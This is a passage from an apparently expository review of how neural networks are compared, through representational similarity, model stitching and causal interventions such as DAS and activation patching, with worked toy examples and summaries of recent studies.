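Grant and colleagues explain in earlier work why the exchange fails. A GRU updates its count from the previous state, so changing that state changes everything that follows. A transformer has no single state to carry forward. It moves information between positions only through attention, and each layer can read only what the previous layer produced. To keep a running count, it would have to finish the count at one position before updating it at the next. That would take a new layer for every step, so a transformer with two layers can't do it for 20 symbols.

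To test this account, Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's entire hidden state at the latest position with one from another sequence. A network that stored its count there should have continued as in the other sequence. Instead, the transformers continued as in the original sequence in 96.4% of trials. Transformers trained on a variant of the task, in which a symbol's position no longer revealed the count, did so in 94.9% of trials.

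The transformers seem to recompute a sum at every step, counting each symbol they have read as 1 and each response as −1. When Grant and colleagues used DAS to exchange these individual values, the IIA was 0.80 for the first group of transformers and 0.94 for the second. They suggest that the first group relied partly on position instead. In a simpler transformer with one layer, they added the contribution of a single symbol and changed the network's stopping point with 100% accuracy.

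If a researcher replaces a hidden state that encodes a count of 3 with one that encodes a count of 5, a GRU should give five more responses, while a transformer will usually give three. RSA and CKA treat the hidden states as a collection of separate points, so neither measures whether the next step depends on them.

The MAS score is the worst result among four directions, which may be the one for putting the transformer's activity into the transformer itself, because changing the transformer's latest state has little effect on it. Grant exchanged hidden states at one position at a time, but exchanged embeddings at every position up to a chosen point. Exchanging the transformer's whole history of hidden states might succeed. The two networks would still differ in the way the original test examined, because the latest state is enough to control the responses of a GRU but not those of a transformer.

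### Retrieving and injecting states in language models

The counting networks are small enough for researchers to work out why an exchange fails, but this is much harder in larger language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether activity from one model could steer another with similar activity. It used three models that generate text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, which reads in both directions.

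He trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer activity into that of another, the target model. For each of 20 new questions, he checked whether the converted activity was closer to the target model's representation of that question than to its representations of the other 19. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. In the second test, he gave the target model the prompt "Answer:" and replaced the activity at its last position with the converted activity for a question. The model wrote 25 tokens, and he checked which of the 20 questions had the representation closest to the model's representation of this text. As a control, he inserted the converted activity for a wrong question.

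| Source and target | Correct question retrieved | Correct question after injection | After control injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 into Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 into Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 into Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 into FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Retrieval scores were about equally good for the first three pairs, but injection had a measurable effect in only one of them. Even in that pair, the generated text was usually related to the question but did not answer it. For example, after receiving the activity for "How many wheels does a standard bicycle have?", Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that an activity pattern from one model can have a causal effect in another, not that the pattern's meaning is transferred.

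The positive result is fragile. Each injection score comes from 30 trials, so 23.3% is seven successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 40%. After correction for testing three pairs, the p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The trials used only ten questions, three times each, so the seven successes may have come from as few as three questions. The statistical test treats all 30 trials as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

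The geometry also gives a less clear starting point than in the example of P and T. Middle-layer CKA between the three left-to-right models was only 0.16 to 0.42. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the one pair for which Cárdenas Piepereit could compare trained and untrained models on every measure, the CKA results were reversed:

| Measure, middle layers | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
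| Alignment by rotation (Procrustes) | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Two models with random weights had a much higher CKA than two models that had learned language. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few units with very large activity, which dominate CKA and Procrustes more in the trained models. That could explain the low trained scores, since two layers that each vary mainly along one direction have a CKA near 0 if those directions are unrelated. It doesn't fully explain the high untrained scores, which probably also reflect the finite-sample bias of ordinary CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this bias can push the score to its maximum even for independent random data. The comparison was prone to this bias because it used only a few dozen words for layers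 with hundreds of units.

The count of shared nearest neighbours gave the expected order, and Cárdenas Piepereit adopted it as his main measure after seeing the problem. But it did not predict the retrieval results well either. Pairs that included FLAN-T5 had scores that overlapped with those of pairs among the other three models, even though retrieval with FLAN-T5's converted activity was no better than chance. He measured similarity on single words and retrieval on whole questions, so the two may not be directly comparable.

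### A different computation or a poor injection?

The two failures with Mistral could mean that it uses its activity differently from the other models, or that the injection was a poor way to make Mistral use it. Several features of the experiment suggest the second explanation. Cárdenas Piepereit changed only one position, and the counting transformers show that such a change can have little effect on a model even when no other model is involved. He suggests other possible causes, including Mistral's size, its lack of training to follow instructions, the choice of layer, and the reduced numerical precision he ran it at, but he did not test which of these mattered.

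The way he converted the activity may have added to the problem. He trained the conversion on one vector for each question. If he made each vector by averaging over the question's tokens, as he did for the single words, the result would not resemble what Mistral normally has at the last position of a prompt. It could be close enough to the right average to pass the retrieval test and still be useless to Mistral's later layers. The conversion was also far from exact, since even for the best pair, half of the converted vectors were closest to the wrong question.

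A control could separate some of these explanations by recording Mistral's own activity for a question and inserting it back into Mistral at the same position. If Mistral then wrote about that question, the insertion method would work, and the failure would lie in the conversion or in a difference between the models. If Mistral did not, the experiment could not have succeeded with activity from any source. The 180 runs that Cárdenas Piepereit reports do not include this control.

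He is open about other limits of the preprint, which he revised in November 2026. AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the statistical analysis and drafted the text under his direction. A panel of AI agents reviewed it in place of independent people. He fixed the criteria for success before each test and published the raw results, so others can check the figures, though doing so would not supply the missing control.

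The evidence for a real difference is much stronger in the other two examples than for Mistral, where a better injection might still work. For P and T, the proof covers every affine map, so a bad fit can't explain the 75% limit. For the counting transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole latest state with a natural one from the same network, which rules out a faulty conversion between networks. They then found smaller parts of the activity that did control the responses.

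## Why can two networks exchange activity when their geometry differs?

A receiving network needs only the part of the source network's activity that its later layers use. RSA and CKA compare all the activity in both layers, including activity that neither network uses. Two layers can therefore have very low RSA or CKA similarity scores and still be interchangeable.

### Network R

Network R takes the same eight inputs as P and also outputs a, but it represents each input as (a, 3c) where P uses (a, 3b). Both layers store the needed feature, a, in the first unit. They differ only in which nuisance feature the second unit stores, and in both layers that feature has nine times the variance of a.

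Two inputs can differ in seven ways, with four pairs for each:

| Features that differ | Squared distance in P | Squared distance in R | Do the outputs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Only b | 36 | 0 | No |
| Only c | 0 | 36 | No |
| a and b | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| a and c | 4 | 40 | Yes |
| b and c | 36 | 36 | No |
| All three | 40 | 40 | Yes |

The Pearson correlation between the two sets of squared distances is −0.20. Linear CKA is also very low, at 1/82, or 0.012, because the only feature in both layers is a, which has a variance of 1 in each. P and T scored 0.98, although no affine map could make P work properly on T's activity.

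P and R can be stitched with zero penalty in both directions. A map that keeps the first unit and sets the second to zero turns P's activity (a, 3b) into (a, 0). R's readout returns the first unit, so the stitched network outputs a on all eight inputs. The same map works from R into P. Direct matching would find this map too, although its R² would be only 0.1. MAS would also give a perfect score, by exchanging a and leaving the nuisance features unchanged.

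The low RSA and CKA scores depend on the choice of inputs. If a researcher used only the four inputs where b = c, P and R would produce identical recordings and get a perfect score on either measure.

### Changing the geometry without changing the output

P and R are invented, but the freedom they illustrate is general. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is in a two-layer linear network. This network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity h, then multiplies h by a readout matrix W₂ to get the output:

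ŷ = W₂W₁x.

Take any invertible matrix Q with as many rows and columns as there are hidden units. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is the same as before for every possible input. The hidden activity, however, has changed from h to Qh. Unless Q only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the activity, the similarity scores can change too.

P is a network of this kind. Suppose Q is the same network with the first unit multiplied by 3 and the second divided by 3, so the layer changes from (a, 3b) to (3a, b). Q's readout divides the first unit by 3, so it still returns a. A linear map converts either layer into the other without error, so no information is lost. But linear CKA between the two layers is 0.22, and their RSA score (Pearson, squared distances) is 0.05.

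No choice of Q turns P into R, because P's layer doesn't contain c. To cover such cases, Braun and colleagues divide the input into three parts. Relevant directions affect the correct output, irrelevant directions vary in the training data without affecting it, and unobserved directions never vary in the training data at all. On the training inputs, the hidden activity of any network that fits the data as well as possible has the form

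h = M x_rel + N x_irr,

where x_rel and x_irr are the relevant and irrelevant parts of the input, and M and N are matrices of weights. M must preserve every relevant direction. N is almost free. It can even mix irrelevant input into the units that carry the relevant input, provided that the layer also holds enough of it elsewhere for the readout to subtract it. A layer that stores (a + 3b, 3b), for example, still gives a if the readout takes the second unit from the first. P and R have the same M and differ only in N.

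Braun and colleagues did not stitch their networks, but in their setting a linear stitch between two such solutions always works on the training inputs. If A and B both fit the same data optimally, a suitable map is

S = (W₂ᴮ)⁺W₂ᴬ,

where ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, as before. The map first computes A's output and then writes it into B's hidden layer in a form that B's readout turns back into the same output. For P and R, this formula gives exactly the map that keeps the first unit and zeroes the second. Such a success is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since it follows from the matching outputs and the linear readouts. It does show that hidden geometry cannot be what decides whether the exchange works.

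### Four families of solutions

All these networks make the same minimal error on the training data. Braun and colleagues sort them into four families by what else their weights minimise. "Size" in the table means the sum of the squared entries. The similarity table contains the dot product of the hidden vectors for every pair of training inputs.

| Family | What the weights minimise besides training error | Similarity table |
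|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Nearly free |
| Least-squares solutions | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Nearly free |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | The size of the hidden activity plus that of the readout weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | The size of the two weight matrices together | Fixed by the training data |

The least-squares condition makes the network's output insensitive to input directions absent from the training data. It restricts only the product W₂W₁, so the hidden-layer representations of the training inputs can vary as much as they can in the general family. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic because their similarity table depends on which weights the network happens to have.

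The two minimum-norm families have no such freedom. Storing irrelevant input makes the hidden activity or the weights larger without changing the output, so N must be zero. M is then fixed except for a rotation or reflection, which leaves every dot product unchanged. Two networks from the same family must therefore have identical similarity tables, even if the activity in their individual units is completely different. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. Either minimum-norm condition would remove 3b and 3c from P and R, leaving a layer that stores only a, and CKA between the two networks would rise from 0.012 to 1.

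Braun and colleagues illustrated the difference with a task in which a network learns where 16 items belong in a tree of categories. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. Each item enters the network as a vector of 16 random numbers, and 31 outputs give its place in the tree. The hidden layer has 16 units, so its activity for all the items forms a 16 × 16 grid. They found a least-squares solution whose grid, plotted as an image, shows an elephant. The network still solves the task, but the clear structure in its similarity table comes from the elephant and does not reflect which items are close together in the tree.

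In the minimum representation-norm solution, the grid looks like noise, but the similarity table reproduces the tree. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the table mixes the tree with similarities among the random input vectors. So even two task-specific networks that compute the same function can score below 1 if they come from different families.

### Comparing networks along a random walk

Braun and colleagues tested how this freedom affects common similarity measures by moving networks randomly among solutions. At each of 100 steps, they made small random changes to the weights and then returned the network to a solution in the same family. The network had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and its task was to map four random input vectors to random targets. They compared pairs of networks with the same function and pairs with different functions.

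RSA scores involving a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, while scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant. The size of the fluctuations may not be typical of real experiments, because four inputs give only six distances to correlate. The proof that the similarity table is almost unconstrained does not depend on this example.

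Linear regression was also a poor indicator of whether two networks computed the same function. Across ten random walks, R² was on average slightly higher between networks with the same function, but it depended more on which family the solutions came from. For pairs with different functions, R² was highest when predicting from a least-squares layer. For pairs with the same function, it was lowest when predicting a least-squares layer from a minimum-norm one. A task with two outputs needs at most two dimensions of hidden activity, while a least-squares layer can use four dimensions for the four inputs. The layer with more dimensions can predict the one with fewer, but not the reverse. The small task exaggerates this effect too, because the layer has more units than there are inputs.

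In a shorter version of the paper, Braun and colleagues say that concluding from the low R² that the networks had different functions would be an invalid rejection of functional equivalence.

They also fitted a linear decoder to the hidden activity at the start of a walk and kept using it unchanged as the network changed. The decoder's error grew quickly, but the network's own output stayed correct because its readout had changed along with the activity. Similarly, an animal's neural responses to a stimulus can drift over days or weeks while its behaviour stays stable. On this account, drift need not mean that the brain has started to compute something different.

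### Noise and generalisation

Trained networks and brains often show geometry that reflects the task, which is puzzling if so many geometries work equally well. Braun and colleagues tested whether any of three further advantages could explain this.

They first considered performance on new data, and derived which solutions to the original task give the lowest error on a second dataset. This condition restricts only the product W₂W₁, so the hidden layer can still have nearly any geometry. These networks can therefore generalise well without a task-specific representation, and their performance on other inputs cannot be predicted from their hidden activity on the original ones.

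Random noise in the inputs gives the same answer. With noise of variance σ² on every input, the expected loss is

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + constant,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Least-squares solutions minimise this, and their hidden layers are nearly free. P and R show why. Noise in b changes P's second unit and noise in c changes R's, but neither change reaches the output.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight does more damage the larger the hidden activity it multiplies, and an error in an input weight does more damage the larger the readout weights that pass it on. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected loss over N training inputs is

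(1/2N)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant),

where X contains the inputs, so W₁X is the hidden activity. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, and their similarity table is fixed. Robustness to noise in the weights therefore does tie the geometry to the task. Braun and colleagues checked the effects of both kinds of noise by averaging the loss over 500,000 random draws at each step of their walks.

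In P, the readout weights are 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. Suppose each weight is off by a random amount with variance σ². The second weight is then no longer zero, so the output includes some of 3b. The a term contributes σ² to the average squared error, and the 3b term contributes 9σ². The table gives the error for P and for three other layers that would stitch with P perfectly in both directions.

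| Layer | Linear CKA with P | Average squared error from readout noise |
|---|---|---|
| (a, 3b), network P | 1 | 10σ² |
| (a, 3c), network R | 0.01 | 10σ² |
| (3a, b) | 0.22 | 10σ² |
| (a, 0) | 0.11 | σ² |

Dropping the nuisance feature cuts the error to a tenth. But the CKA scores do not show which layer is more robust, since R has the lowest score with P but exactly the same error as P. The error depends on the total size of the hidden activity, which CKA and RSA discard when they normalise their tables.

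Whether real networks are under any such pressure depends on how they are trained. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises the sum of squared weights, the quantity that minimum weight-norm solutions minimise. Gradient descent can also favour solutions with small weights without an explicit penalty. Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of particular training methods, and argue against assuming that function and geometry correspond without evidence that the bias applies.

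### Networks with a nonlinearity

Practical networks put a nonlinear function between their layers, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A general Q then no longer works, because the researcher records the activity after the ReLU, and no change to W₁ can reproduce an arbitrary mixture of the ReLU's outputs. The geometry can still vary without changing the network's output, however. For example, a unit with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, such as P's second unit, never affects the output but contributes to every distance.

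Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. They then adjusted the weights so that the hidden activity for 1,024 training images, plotted together, resembled a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept the same label. Preserving the labels is a weaker condition than the one in the linear case, because the ten output values can change without changing the label, and the network could respond differently to images outside the training set.

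They therefore also used changes that leave the output exactly the same. Starting from networks trained with eight different random starting points, they made four modified versions:

| Change | Worse under input noise? | Worse under weight noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by it | No | Yes |
| Add units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | No | Yes |
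| Copy each unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | No | Yes, but less |
| Change how the network responds to input directions absent from the training data | Yes | No |

With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the error on test images. All of these results, including the last row, fit the linear theory. The incoming weights for corner pixels that are black in every training image have no effect until noise brightens those pixels.

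Copying every unit the same number of times multiplies all dot products between activity patterns by the same amount, so linear CKA with the original network is exactly 1. The copied networks were still less robust to noise in the weights than the original. Neither a low nor a perfect CKA score shows whether two networks differ in robustness.

Braun and colleagues built the elephant networks deliberately and did not address how training would reach such solutions. Their results prove that networks can differ in geometry without differing in function, but not that this is common. Almudévar and Ortega provide evidence that it also happens in ordinary trained networks, where they often found high stitching accuracy between layers with low representational similarity.

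### Does a low RSA score mean a different computation?

P and R pass three of the four tests of "shared computation" described at the start. They have the same input-output function. Their layers contain the same task information, since each stores *a*. They also use *a* in the same way, since swapping it between inputs or between the networks changes the output as predicted. The fourth test, a match between individual units, holds for the only unit that affects the output. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from an RSA score of −0.20 that the networks compute *a* differently, unless unused activity counts as part of the computation.

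If we allow that exception, "different computation" no longer means that the networks solve their task differently, which is what most researchers want to know. Someone could still defend it, because P does compute 3b from its input and a complete description of the network would include it.

Different similarity tables are better evidence of different functions when there is reason to think that both networks store little beyond what the task requires and are under the same norm constraint. In the linear theory, two minimum representation-norm networks trained on the same inputs and targets must have identical similarity tables, so if the tables of two such networks differ, the networks must have learned different functions. Even in this theory, networks that compute different functions can have identical tables. For example, a network that outputs a and one that outputs −a have the same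 minimal similarity table, because the readout alone determines the sign.

Outside this special case, a low score has several possible explanations. The networks may store different nuisance features, as P and R do, or give the same features different amounts of variance, as (a, 3b) and (3a, b) do. The score may also reflect the choice of correlation, as with the symbol embeddings that Grant's networks could exchange despite low RSA. Or the networks may solve the task in different ways. Stitching can help separate these possibilities. If a linear map fitted by direct matching works in both directions, the networks differ mostly in activity that the later layers don't need.

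### Why geometry may still matter

A critic could reply that researchers care about more than how a network performs its current task with its current weights. P and R would differ on new tasks. A new linear readout could recover b without error from P but only at chance from R, and c without error from R but only at chance from P. The low CKA score reflects this difference, while a stitch fitted to the current task does not. This is consistent with the theorem about generalisation, which concerns the error of a network as it stands, not how easily it could be retrained.

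*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this reply. It studies small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so running a network on every pixel produces an image that shows the network's entire behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to copy its output, and the two skulls are practically identical.

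The two networks' hidden layers differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers, only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the mouth taller while the image remains recognizable as a skull, whereas in the trained network it distorts the image in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues got similar results with two other images. They also examined the trained network's main directions of variance for order that a rotation might reveal, but found no sign of it.

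Further training changes the weights, so the bred network could plausibly learn a new face more easily. In a position paper, Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that disordered representations could also harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning in large models. Their skull experiment does not measure how quickly either network learns anything new. They compared the networks by looking at images of the units and of the altered outputs, which doesn't establish that RSA or CKA would capture the relevant difference. Bertram and colleagues' specialist networks had nearly perfect RSA scores despite their unusual internal organisation.

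Geometry seems to track behaviour in at least some ordinary networks. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared similarity measures with behavioural ones in vision models. Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best rotation, agreed well with the behavioural measures, while linear regression agreed only moderately. This would make sense if standard training usually avoids solutions as arbitrary as the elephants. But agreement in behaviour is a different test from exchanging activity, and a measure that tracks behaviour on average can still rate a pair like P and R as dissimilar.

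## When does successful stitching mislead?

Good performance by a stitched network doesn't always show that the two networks represent similar information. The receiving network's later layers need only enough information to choose the right output, and sometimes they can get it from activity about something else. Researchers often infer similarity anyway. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reason that if two representations can serve similar purposes, they must in some sense encode similar information.

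This can happen with network P, which stores (a, 3b) and outputs a. Suppose the source network stores only b. Over all eight inputs, the stitched network is right half the time, as before. But if the researcher uses only the four inputs where a = b, the map from x to (x, 0) gives the right answer on all of them, so the penalty is zero even though the source network doesn't store a. The same stitched network is wrong on the other four inputs.

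### Stitching colours into digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, created this situation in trained networks. They gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, one colour per digit, so that either the colour or the shape was enough to identify the digit. They trained one network on images with random background colours, which made it rely on shape, and another on images with random digits, which it had to classify by colour. Both were over 98% accurate on the images where colour and digit matched.

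They then stitched the colour network into the digit network at five depths, using the matching images and a 1×1 convolution. At every depth, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks are fully compatible, even though one recognises colours and the other shapes.

The colour network may pass on the digit's shape without using it, and the digit network's later layers may then use that shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained the source network only on plain patches of colour, and the receiving network on grey digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. They then fitted and tested the map on colour patches alone. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every depth.

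They also tried this without a source network, using 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. The digit network's later layers could classify these too. The results were more mixed in larger networks. Smith and colleagues used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs, on recordings of ten kinds of birdsong, and on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with misleading textures that forces a network to rely on shape. The table gives the accuracy at three of the six cuts they tried.

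| Source activity | Receiving network | First cut | Fourth cut | Last cut | Receiving network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 46.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet network | ImageNet | 10.6% | 30.3% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

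These figures come from single runs, and some of them are from different tasks. The 88.4% is accuracy on ten kinds of photograph and the 78.0% is on ten kinds of birdsong, which may be harder. Smith and colleagues rest their claims on the controlled digit experiments and treat the larger ones as supporting evidence.

The experiments with colour patches and noise also depart from the usual test, because the map is trained on labels unrelated to the receiving network's own task. Only the first experiment, with matching colours and digits, follows the usual procedure. Colour determines the digit in those images, so successful stitching correctly indicates that both networks hold the same task information about them, but it doesn't show that the networks extract the same features.

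### One usable pattern per class

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work mainly because the source activity is well clustered. Suppose it falls into ten tight clusters, one per class. The map can send each cluster to a pattern that the receiving network produces for some correctly classified image, and the later layers will then output that image's class. An unrestricted affine map can always do this, whatever the clusters represent, if no cluster centre is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Ten random centres in nine or more dimensions almost always meet this condition.

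A 1×1 convolution has less freedom, which may partly explain why the noise failed at the first cut into the ImageNet network. However, Smith and colleagues suggest that slightly longer training might have been enough.

Two further results fit this account. First, increasing the noise around each centre made the clusters overlap more, and accuracy fell. The second result came from a digit network that was cut in two and rejoined with a map. The map was fitted to labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 should come out as an 8. This also worked, especially at later cuts. The network can distinguish a 7 from an 8, so its activity for each must hold different information, but the map can still turn one into the other.

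Stitching accuracy may partly measure how well the source network's activity separates the classes, which a researcher could measure without a second network. The failure to stitch the Stylized ImageNet network into the ImageNet network also fits this explanation. The Stylized ImageNet network was only 56% accurate on its own task, so its activity probably separated the classes poorly.

### How much the map does by itself

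When the stitch is placed just before the final classifier, only one linear step of the receiving network remains. If the rows of that step's weight matrix W are linearly independent, the pseudoinverse formula that connected Braun and colleagues' linear networks also works here. For any linear classifier V of the source activity, the map W⁺V makes the stitched network reproduce V whatever the receiving network has learned, so stitching at this point is equivalent to fitting a linear probe to the source activity.

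That weakens the birdsong result, because the stitched network beat the receiving network's own accuracy only at the last cut. The noise result is stronger evidence because accuracy had already reached 100% at the fourth cut, where the receiving network still had nonlinear layers that the map could not replace.

The map can also add processing at earlier cuts. When Smith and colleagues stitched the digit network to itself and tested it on images with matching colours, its accuracy rose. Bansal and colleagues, however, take an improvement as a sign that the source has the better representation. The colour network improved the digit network, but at some layers the digit network also improved the colour network, and they can't both have the better representation.

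*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using the random-weights control to measure unwanted learning by the stitching map. But this control is easy for a late layer to beat, because a random network's activity usually doesn't cluster by class. Clustered noise would be harder to beat. If a trained source does no better than noise with the same number of clusters, its success is little evidence of similarity beyond the clustering.

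### Late layers in place of early ones

Most stitching studies join layers at the same depth, but Hernandez and colleagues tried every combination of depths. They trained 16 small ResNets, each with 10 to 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. A source layer worked well with nearly every receiving layer at the same relative depth or earlier, where relative depth is the fraction of a network's blocks that come before the cut. They had expected each source layer to work well with only one or two layers at a similar depth. In these cases, accuracy was often near 90%, about the same as that of the original networks.

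Stitching with random networks mostly failed, so the stitching maps weren't powerful enough to solve the task alone. It succeeded only near the ends of the networks, where the stitched model uses little of the random network.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late activity may contain all that the receiving network needs, since a classifier can discard everything about an image except its class. Or the map may produce unrealistic activity that happens to make the receiving network give the right answer, a kind of "hacking". To test the second explanation, they measured how far the mapped activity was from the receiving network's natural activity. As a baseline, they fitted a second map to reproduce the natural activity directly. The first map's output was usually further from the natural activity than the second's, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted, so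 they called the test inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity tested for this problem with a check that any similarity measure should pass. Within one network, the layer most similar to layer 5 should be layer 5 itself. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, layer 5 of one should be most similar to layer 5 of the other. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often the correct layer was the most similar under each measure.

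| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Different ResNets | Different transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Mismatch at the cut after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching often found some other layer more similar to a layer than the layer itself. Training on the task must have caused this failure, because the fit started from direct matching, which correctly finds each layer most similar to itself. Near-ties probably account for many of the errors. If most stitched networks reach almost the original network's accuracy, small differences decide which layer ranks first. That would make the errors less strange, but a score that is nearly the same for every pair of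 layers is not much use for identifying which layers are alike.

The check also assumes that the score measures similarity. If stitching only tests whether the later layers can use the activity they receive, a layer's own activity need not always score highest. Activity from a later layer has been processed further and might work better.

### Activity that never occurs naturally

Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether task-loss matching relies on unnatural activity. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's ordinary activity from its activity on unrelated images, then applied the detector to the mapped activity. A score of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish mapped activity from the layer's own, and 1 means it always can. With task-loss matching, many scores were close to 1, even for stitches with excellent accuracy. Mapped activity was unnatural even for some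 layers stitched to themselves, where training started from a map that changes nothing. With direct matching, the stitches that worked well had natural-looking activity.

They conclude that task-loss matching fails their check because of unnatural activity. Unnatural activity probably contributes, but it can also be harmless. For example, a detector of unnatural activity would flag every state (a, 0) that a stitching map sends into P, even though the unnatural zero does not affect P's readout.

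*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a divergence like this harmless because it lies in the behavioural null space. It calls a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive during natural activity but affects the output after an intervention.

The paper gives a small example. Four numbers h₁ to h₄ feed three ReLU units, and the network answers A if the units' sum is above zero and B otherwise. The third unit computes

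max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Suppose a layer produces the patterns (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit in a later layer is 0 for all four patterns. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B pattern becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A. But in the later layer, the first two units are 0 and the third is 0.5, so the answer comes entirely from a unit that never takes part in recognising A.

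A hidden pathway can also leave the output unchanged in one context and alter it in another. The paper adds a layer with a third possible answer, C, and a separate context signal. The altered state still gives A when the signal is weak, but it gives C when the signal is 0.9. No natural state would give C at that strength. A researcher who tested only weak signals would miss the change to C.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that P's later layers can use the source's a, the unnatural zero in the second unit doesn't matter. If she claims that A's natural mechanism runs through the three units as her intervention suggests, the hidden pathway makes the claim wrong. Divergence is common. In three widely used kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, the altered activity was further from natural activity than natural samples were from each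 other.

### A direction that only seems to matter

Even an intervention on a single direction can create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can work by combining two unrelated directions. Along the disconnected direction, activity differs between inputs but never affects the output. Along the dormant direction, activity could affect the output but doesn't differ between inputs. The misleading direction lies halfway between them:

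v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2.

Consider a component with two units. The first unit can change the output but is always 0. The second stores b, which is −1 or 1 depending on the input, and has no effect on the output. The component's activity is therefore (0, b), and patching the whole component does not change the output. Suppose we instead patch only the direction (1, 1)/√2, from an input with b = 1 into one with b = −1. This adds (1, 1) to the activity, which changes from (0, −1) to (1, 0). The output changes because the first unit is now 1, so the network appears to use b, even though the patch itself created the connection between b and the output.

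Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. The correct completion is the other name. DAS found a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. This layer was an MLP, which expands the activity to many units and then compresses it. The compression ignores many directions, so DAS has many disconnected ones to use. DAS also found a direction in the main stream of activity that all the layers share, and that one held up in further tests of the mechanism.

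Makelov and colleagues found the same effect with facts. A researcher can change a model's answer to a factual question, such as where a landmark is, with a very simple edit to one weight matrix. Such edits can work even on weights that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may be activating a dormant pathway.

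Another possible reading is that the component does hold the variable, in two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general explanation, because it would have to apply to nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. In the two-unit example, a researcher can check by removing the ignored part of the direction. This leaves only the first unit, which is the same for every input, so the patch no longer has any effect.

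Stitching constrains the map even less, because a map fitted to the task can write into a dormant direction whether or not the receiving network has a disconnected one.

### Any network, any algorithm

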